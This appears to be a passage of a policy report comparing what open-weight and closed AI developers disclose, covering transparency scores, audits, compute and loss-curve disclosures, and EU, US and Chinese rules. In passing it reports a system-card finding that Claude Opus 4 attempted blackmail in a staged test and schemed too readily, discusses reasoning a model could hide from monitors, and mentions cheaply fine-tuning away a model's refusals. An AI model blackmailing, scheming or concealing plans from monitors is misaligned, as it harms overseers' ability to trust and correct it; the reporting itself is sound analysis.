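The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones 35. Two high scores raise the open average, however, and the open developers' median was 32, below the closed developers' 37. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta finished in the bottom half.

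Dividing the companies by business model explains more. Wan and colleagues count a company as business-focused if it sells access to its model through an API but has no consumer app. These are the average scores:

| | Open-weight flagship | Closed flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | 81 (AI21 Labs, IBM) | 56 (Amazon, Writer) |
| All others | 30 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta) | 28 (Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) |

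Openness made almost no difference to the total score outside the business-focused group. The 25-point gap in the top row could easily be chance, because each cell has only two companies and one of them, IBM, scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history.

IBM and Writer were also the only two companies to state what their models cost to build, which other developers treat as secret. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run. The rest went on data processing, trial runs and post-training. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.576 million for V3 left out most costs of that kind. The final run was only a fifth of IBM's budget, though that share may not hold for a model many times larger.

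### Do open developers describe construction and closed ones safety?

The Index's scores by topic can be used to test this idea. The table gives the average share of available points. The last two columns compare the three best-known open developers with three leading closed ones.

| Topic | All 5 open | All 8 closed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information, including architecture | 80% | 13% | 75% | 8% |
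| Computing power | 40% | 17% | 26% | 4% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 52% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Size and content of the data | 32% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Risks | 40% | 28% | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards in the model | 32% | 40% | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 45% | 10% | 57% |
| Usage data | 20% | 28% | 0% | 27% |

Among the six large developers, the open ones disclosed far more about architecture and computing power, and the closed ones far more about risks, safeguards and monitoring. The two groups scored equally low on disclosing where their training data came from. The scores imply that all five open developers described their architecture in detail and that none of the eight closed ones did.

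The pattern is much weaker across all 13 companies. Only four published the results of risk tests when they released their models, and two of those were AI21 Labs and IBM, whose flagship models are open-weight. Publishing weights therefore doesn't stop a company from reporting on safety.

One indicator in the safeguards row favors closed models, because it covers how a company prevents theft of its weights. Without it, the three large open developers would score 8% and the three closed ones 58%, so that indicator doesn't explain the gap. Nationality might explain part of the gap, since two of the three open developers are Chinese and all three closed ones are American. But Meta is American and scored no points for safeguards in the model.

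OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models, which allows a comparison within one company. For o3, a closed model, it earned no points on model information or computing power. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model released the same year, it published the architecture and the number of chip-hours. It still described the training data in only three sentences, and it reported extensive safety tests. Releasing the weights changed OpenAI's disclosures about how the model was built much more than those about data or safety.

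Closed developers disclose more about safety, largely through their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, is more than 100 pages long and includes findings that embarrass the company. In one staged scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. An outside tester, Apollo Research, advised against releasing an early version because it schemed too readily. The card has only a short section on training data and gives no parameter count.

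Outsiders can't fully check such a card, because some of the results come from early versions that only Anthropic and its chosen testers could use. Developers of open-weight models often report fewer safety tests, but anyone with enough hardware can run their own tests on those models.

### What an audit misses when it reads only the model card

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), a study from Concordia University in Canada, examined how much an audit's result depends on which documents the auditor reads. The researchers looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as licensing, privacy, wages and emissions, for 26 downloadable models that can write code.

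A language model answered five increasingly demanding questions about each document. The first asks whether the document mentions the aspect at all, and the last whether it gives something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link. The score s is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". If D is the set of documents the audit reads, then a model's score on aspect a is that of its best document:

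score(a) = max s(d, a), taken over every document d in D

Adding documents made a large difference:

| Documents included | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the developer's documents listed in the card's metadata | 2.58 |
| Plus the developer's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus referenced documents by other organizations | 2.82 |

The formula uses the best document, so adding documents to the audit could never lower the score. But the score rose enough to show that model cards leave out much of what developers have published. The share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%.

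The increases were also uneven, so an index based only on model cards can't be corrected by adding the same amount to every score. The gpt-oss family scored lowest of the ten on its cards alone, at 0.87, but rose to 2.13 when linked documents were included. OpenAI puts most of its information in a separate PDF, which it also calls a model card. OLMo rose from 1.86 to 3.31. Following the references for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code added nothing, so it stayed at 1.10 and finished last.

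Reading only the cards can reverse a trend. Among large changes between one release and the next, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, but with the references included, there were 7 declines and 16 improvements. One of those 7 declines was for OLMo, a fully open model. The reports for its first two generations give training emissions of about 70 and 154 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the OLMo 3 report gives no figure. An audit of the cards alone would have found no change, because none of them mentions emissions.

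Following references also creates errors. StarCoder2-15B received full marks for emissions because its card links to a paper that gives figures only for the two smaller versions. Code Llama's card gives 65.3 tonnes for nine models, while its paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Xu and colleagues found that removing the mistaken links they had identified hardly changed the averages, but such errors can still mislead someone looking up a single model.

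The audit included no closed models and no tests of dangerous capabilities, so it can't show which kind of developer discloses more. The language model's scores matched human scores exactly in about 76% of cases, while two human graders matched each other in 79% of a smaller set. The rank correlation between family scores and the 2024 Transparency Index rose from 0.26 to 0.66 when the audit included references, but with only six developers, even the higher figure could be due to chance.

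The result of a comparison depends as much on the questions asked as on the documents examined. The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, assesses models on 14 criteria, including data, weights, training code, documentation and licences. Its entry for gpt-oss has notes on the weights, hardware, model card and licence, but none on data sources, training code or a datasheet. None of the 14 criteria concerns safety tests or usage, so a developer could satisfy all of them without testing whether its model is dangerous.

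### Four models compared

This table counts a statement no matter where the developer made it. It uses Claude 4, which Wan and colleagues graded in 2025, as the closed model because the Index hasn't graded Claude 4's 2026 successors.

| | Kimi K3 | gpt-oss | OLMo 3 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Computing power | None known | Partly: chip-hours, but no exact token count | Partly: energy use, but no emissions | Absent |
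| Training data | None known | Partly: broad topics and a cut-off date | Stated, and the data is public | Partly: some sources, but no size or mix |
| Benchmarks | Stated, with most settings | Stated | Stated, with code | Stated, but without the code and prompts to repeat them |
| Safety tests | None known | Stated, including worst-case tests | Partly: standard safety benchmarks | Stated |
| Deployed safeguards | None known | Partly: trained refusals, with filters left to hosts | None known | Stated, with tests of how well they work |
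| Usage | None known | None known | None known | Partly: types of use, but not the total amount |

"None known" is a weaker claim than "absent", since information can easily sit in a document that few people read, as ES-Trace shows. Still, the four releases differ greatly. Kimi K3 and Claude 4 disclose nearly opposite things, and benchmarks are the only row in which both have a clear statement. OLMo 3 gives the fullest account of how the model was built, and gpt-oss combines a published architecture with detailed safety tests. None of the four has a clear statement in every row.

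Anthropic can see how people use Claude and has published an analysis of a million conversations. Developers can't see private use of open weights, but they can say what they don't know. IBM and Writer reported to the Index that they lack key information about how customers use their models, yet IBM still earned 80% of the points for usage data and Writer earned 100%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

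Developers of closed models disclosed very little about computing power or the results of pre-training until the last weeks of 2026, when two of them began to disclose more.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's record of pre-training loss. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss on text the model did not see in training, so a lower number means better predictions. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year.

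According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 40% to 47%:

e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40 and e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Developers rarely publish results for models that customers can't use.

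*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls OpenAI's record "great and rare transparency", which is fair. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves show only how fast the companies are improving, and don't reveal a model's size, data or training method. The curves' heights can't be compared because each company uses its own data and units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out. Outsiders also can't check the curves, because the models and the test text are private. With an open-weight base model, anyone can measure the loss on any text.

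Anthropic also gave its first broad statement on training compute for 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and several took far fewer. The count includes both pre-training and post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable, to have used more.

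Anthropic's limit is about five to ten times the rough estimate of 10 to 21 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training Kimi K3. The limit is vague and covers a whole group of models, but Moonshot is not known to have made a comparable statement about K3, even though K3's weights are public. DeepSeek has been more open than either company, because readers can calculate V4's pre-training compute from its parameter and token counts.

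The limit is a poor guide to what Anthropic spends. A training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, at $2 per chip-hour and the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The training run would be less than 2% of that. The rest presumably goes on experiments, other training runs and serving customers.

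In September, Anthropic described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how it divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. In the 2025 Index, only DeepSeek, IBM and Writer had disclosed how they allocate computing power internally. Anthropic also said it would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they could monitor such figures themselves.

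### Why the two groups disclose different things

A company that publishes weights can't keep most of the architecture secret, and it has a good reason to explain the design to the companies that will host the model. Closed developers have no similar reason to publish their designs, and doing so could help their rivals.

Training computing power is different because the weights don't reveal it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, and that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that disclosing it has a drawback. Pachocki said much the same about disclosing OpenAI's loss record. Both decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback.

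Each company also had an argument to support, so disclosures of this kind may stop once the argument is over. OpenAI wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic wanted governments to stop relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the statement more credible. But the reason he gave, that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, also promotes the company.

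The large open and closed developers probably tied on data acquisition because training data carries legal risk for everyone. Safety tests carry legal risk too. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests because good results sell models, whereas reporting risks could help someone sue them.

A closed developer that finds a danger in its model can describe its service's safeguards in the same document and present the problem as handled. An open-weight developer can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. If its tests find a serious danger, its main options are to delay the release, remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private. It therefore has a stronger reason not to test for dangers, or not to publish what it finds. OpenAI did test gpt-oss for dangers before releasing it, but it earns most of its money from closed models and could have cancelled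 the release without losing much.

Customers can push developers to disclose more. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about data and testing, and IBM advertises its Granite models on these grounds. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on industry-wide incentives. The scores support that view, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored 39 to IBM's 95.

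## What do laws and voluntary standards require developers to document?

The EU's AI Act requires large developers to record most of what open-weight releases leave out, including training computation, energy use and data sources, but most of this information goes to regulators rather than the public. The safety laws of California and New York apply only above a threshold of training computation that no open-weight model is known to have reached. China's rules apply more to services than to downloadable models. Voluntary guidance goes further than these laws on safety.

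### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, images or video. Kimi K2 took about 30 times that many operations to train. The guidelines aren't binding, as Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) points out.

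| Duty | Who receives the information | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information on capabilities and limits | Companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | No general duty to publish it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | The public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
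| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | AI Office | No | No | Yes |

Open-source developers must still publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission confirms in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The AI Act requires this because, according to its preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss with only three sentences on its training data.

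To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that set restrictions based on the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, clearly meets these conditions. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly doesn't, because hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement. Moonshot would therefore have to provide the full documentation for K3 even if the model posed no systemic risk.

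### When a model is too large for the exemption

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ total operations. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. An open licence makes no difference above this threshold, because being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. The preamble adds that developers may find it harder to fix problems once a model is openly available.

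K3 would reach the line after pre-training on about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

K3 probably exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and the guidelines also count post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training, 3% below the threshold. If gpt-oss-120b was trained as efficiently as DeepSeek-V3, it took only about 2.6 × 10²⁴. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is known to have published a total, so outsiders can't be certain which rules apply to K3 and V4-Pro, two of the most capable open-weight models of 2026.

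### What goes into the Model Documentation Form

Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not they sign. The code's transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which covers the architecture, parameter count, licence, stages of training, origin of the data, training time, total computation and energy use.

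The form lists who is entitled to see each entry. The AI Office and national authorities can request the figures on computation and energy. Companies building on the model get a shorter set of facts, such as its size range, its inputs and outputs, and the software it needs. The Code encourages developers to publish parts of the form but doesn't require them to. If Moonshot has completed the form for K3, a regulator could learn the token count even though it isn't public.

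The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that, because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Developers can also sign just part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

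### What a training-content summary contains

The Commission's template for the public summary is a six-page form in three parts: general information, data sources, and data processing. Developers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text they used: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They also state whether they used public datasets, licensed data, their own web crawls, user data or synthetic data, and give a cut-off date.

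Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found that the top size band on the EU's summary form already includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek's technical report, which gives a figure of over 32 trillion tokens for V4, is more precise than the form. If a summary for K3 listed the top band, readers still couldn't tell whether the model was trained on more than 16 trillion tokens.

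According to PYMNTS, the form requires developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of data. Small companies can list fewer. A newspaper could use the list to find out whether its website was a major source. Developers must also list the main public datasets, PYMNTS reports, so Maynard goes too far in saying that the form requires no dataset names. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the form requires very little information about licensed data, a gap that matters more as developers buy more of their text.

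The section on synthetic data is the most relevant to the dispute over Claude. The template has separate fields for the models that generated training data, one for models on the market and one for other models. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, an accurate summary would have to name Claude. No other public document on K3 calls for such a direct answer from the company.

But nobody routinely audits the answers. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't investigate whether the developer used a particular work (Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*). Authors still have to prove in a national court that a developer used their work and infringed their rights.

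### Which open-weight developers have published one

Any model placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025 needs a summary of its training content at release. Older models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, have until 2 August 2027. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the extension. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must post the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, which for most open-weight models includes the Hugging Face page.

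Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 didn't say it was meant to meet the legal duty. By 2 December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models as missing one. The lab grades each summary on transparency (whether it is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

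| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| MiniMax M3 | C+ | C |
| Tencent Hy3 | C+ | C |
| Google Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| gpt-oss | None found | None found |
| IBM Granite 4.2 | None found | None found |

The grades reflect the quality of the document, not the truth of its answers. Developers that use few kinds of data also have less to explain, which helps Apertus and SmolLM3. According to Maynard, both developers said they used no user data, commercially licensed data or crawls of their own. In the Phi-4 summary, Microsoft failed to answer whether it had used public data, replying instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information.

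Publishing weights does not guarantee a good summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, got a C+ for transparency, while DeepSeek-V4 got a D+. Both got a D+ for usefulness. IBM's absence is surprising because it scored 95 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' Transparency Index. IBM may have disclosed much of the same information elsewhere, but the law requires developers to provide it on the Commission's form.

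In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since appeared on the tracker. Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM models are listed neither as having summaries nor as missing them. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, so a model's absence from it doesn't mean the model is exempt. K3 came out nearly a year after the cut-off and has no known summary.

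### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems that summer but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

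The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies, including some that had published no training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, declined to name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The new Chinese summaries may be a response to these requests, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek or Tencent received one.

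In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) calls this the strongest measure in the Act. The measure is much weaker against open-weight models because people who have already downloaded one would keep their copies. Checking documents before release therefore matters more for these models, but the AI Office has no role for most of them until they reach the market.

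No fines under these rules were known by early December. The AI Office may struggle to check so many developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Other companies can help the office find problems, since a European business that builds on K3 and can't get proper documentation can now complain to it.

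### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total (Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, 2026). When a developer deploys such a model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use, and the languages and kinds of output it supports. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk.

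SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, because it defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. It has no exemption for open-source models, but in practice its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excludes them. The estimate for K3's pre-training is at most about a fifth of that, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a tenth. Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were also below the threshold, so the law's requirement to report on each new model no longer covers many of the most capable closed models either.

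New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It has the same thresholds for computation and revenue, and also requires developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company that only publishes weights would have to report the incidents it learned about.

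California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, applies much more broadly, to generative AI systems of any size offered to Californians since 2022, even free ones. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic data. Anyone who substantially changes a system by fine-tuning it must do the same for the new version.

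The law probably covers a downloadable model that people can run straight away, but it refers to systems and services, and a court might have to decide whether weights alone are a system. The required summary can be very general. OpenAI's few sentences on gpt-oss cover some of the items but omit whether the data included personal or copyrighted material.

### China's rules and the Safety Governance Framework

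China's main binding rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on the dangers of advanced AI. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so they would cover a company that hosted a model for the Chinese public, but largely not one that only uploaded weights for others to run.

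Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all run public services, so Chinese regulators can require them during an inspection to explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Regulators could therefore obtain the information missing from K3's public documents, but the Measures don't require Moonshot to publish it.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance. According to Tse and colleagues, who cite this version but call it 2.0 in one passage, model providers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules under the framework. Providers should tell users about a downloaded model's risks and about their own security responsibilities, and should specify prohibited uses. K3's model card and licence,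 released two months earlier, would meet little of this, since the card has no section on risks and the licence lists no prohibited uses.

Other countries have mostly done less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in a category that combines data governance, supply-chain security and the open-source ecosystem.

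### What the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework asks for

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the most detailed guidance written specifically for open-weight models near the frontier. They recommend that developers release a detailed model card, a technical report and evaluation data with the weights. They also want estimates of the remaining risk to reflect uncertainty about whether safeguards will survive further training.

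Their most unusual request concerns models that reason at length before they answer. A model could form a harmful plan in its reasoning and still give a harmless-looking answer, so they ask developers to disclose three things:

- Whether extended reasoning is switched on.
- Whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final answer.
- What risk the monitoring leaves unaddressed.

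This would be useful for K3, which always reasons before it answers, but the amount of monitoring depends on who runs the model. Moonshot might monitor all the reasoning on its own service, while a private copy has no monitoring unless its owner adds some. A model card should therefore describe the two cases separately. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss provides part of this information by explaining why the company avoided training directly on the reasoning.

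The request also seems inconsistent with the rest of the framework. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Even if they are right, a company deploying an open model still needs to know whether the model might deceive it, so the disclosure they propose is worth having.

Z.AI published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, it published hacking scores and staged the release, but it isn't known to have published the results of its final safety evaluation or how it monitors the model's reasoning. Both models came out before the framework, so Z.AI didn't break a commitment. Its next major release will be a fairer test of whether it follows the framework, which is voluntary and includes no procedure for checking compliance.

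The framework also calls for less documentation than EU law of how developers build their models. Its list of documents to release with the weights doesn't specifically include a description of the training data, the computation used or the energy consumed. A developer could follow the list closely and still leave out most of what is missing from K3's documents.

### Do these duties burden small developers?

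University groups and volunteer projects have no compliance departments, and rules written for large companies could discourage them from publishing. The maximum EU fine is €15 million for any organisation with a turnover below €500 million, so it is harsher relative to turnover for smaller organisations. The EU says it considers proportionality for smaller companies (EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*), but a volunteer project would still have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

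The early training data summaries suggest that the paperwork is manageable. The best ones came from small or non-commercial projects, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none as of March 2026. Tech Policy Press, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argues that well-funded companies should be able to manage it too. This is a good response to large companies that complain about the cost. The summaries are weaker evidence about small developers, because those that found the form too hard wouldn't have published one. Fully open projects also have an easier job because they have already documented their data.

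The policy institute Bruegel thinks transparency and safety duties add almost nothing to what leading developers already do, partly because their models can fill in the forms. It is more worried about copyright rules, which can reduce the amount of training data and raise its price. Small developers would also face any price increase, and a simpler form wouldn't reduce it.

EU law already varies developers' duties by a model's training computation, openness and systemic risk. Models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations are generally exempt from the rules for general-purpose models. Qualifying open models are exempt from two of the four basic duties, and only models presumed or found to pose systemic risk are subject to the full set. People who fine-tune someone else's model usually have no duties under these rules, because the guidelines count them as a new provider only if they use more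 than about a third of the original model's training computation. For K3, that threshold would probably be at least as much computation as all of K2's pre-training used.

That rule protects hobbyists, but it also shows why computation is a weak measure of risk. Yong and colleagues' expert removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for under $500. At $2 per chip-hour and DeepSeek-V3's training speed, $500 buys about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far too few to trigger any documentation duty. Someone could post the resulting model, which may be more dangerous than the original, without having to describe what had changed.

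Tse and colleagues would base the requirements on a model's capability instead. A model more capable than the best closed ones would need intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation and the community's own rules. This fits the risk better, and it would spare most small developers the heavier requirements, since their models are rarely near the frontier. But someone has to test a model to know which group it belongs to, and testing takes more work than counting the operations used in training. A regulator could use training computation or a few easy-to-run public benchmarks to decide which models need a closer look, and reserve the intensive tests for those.
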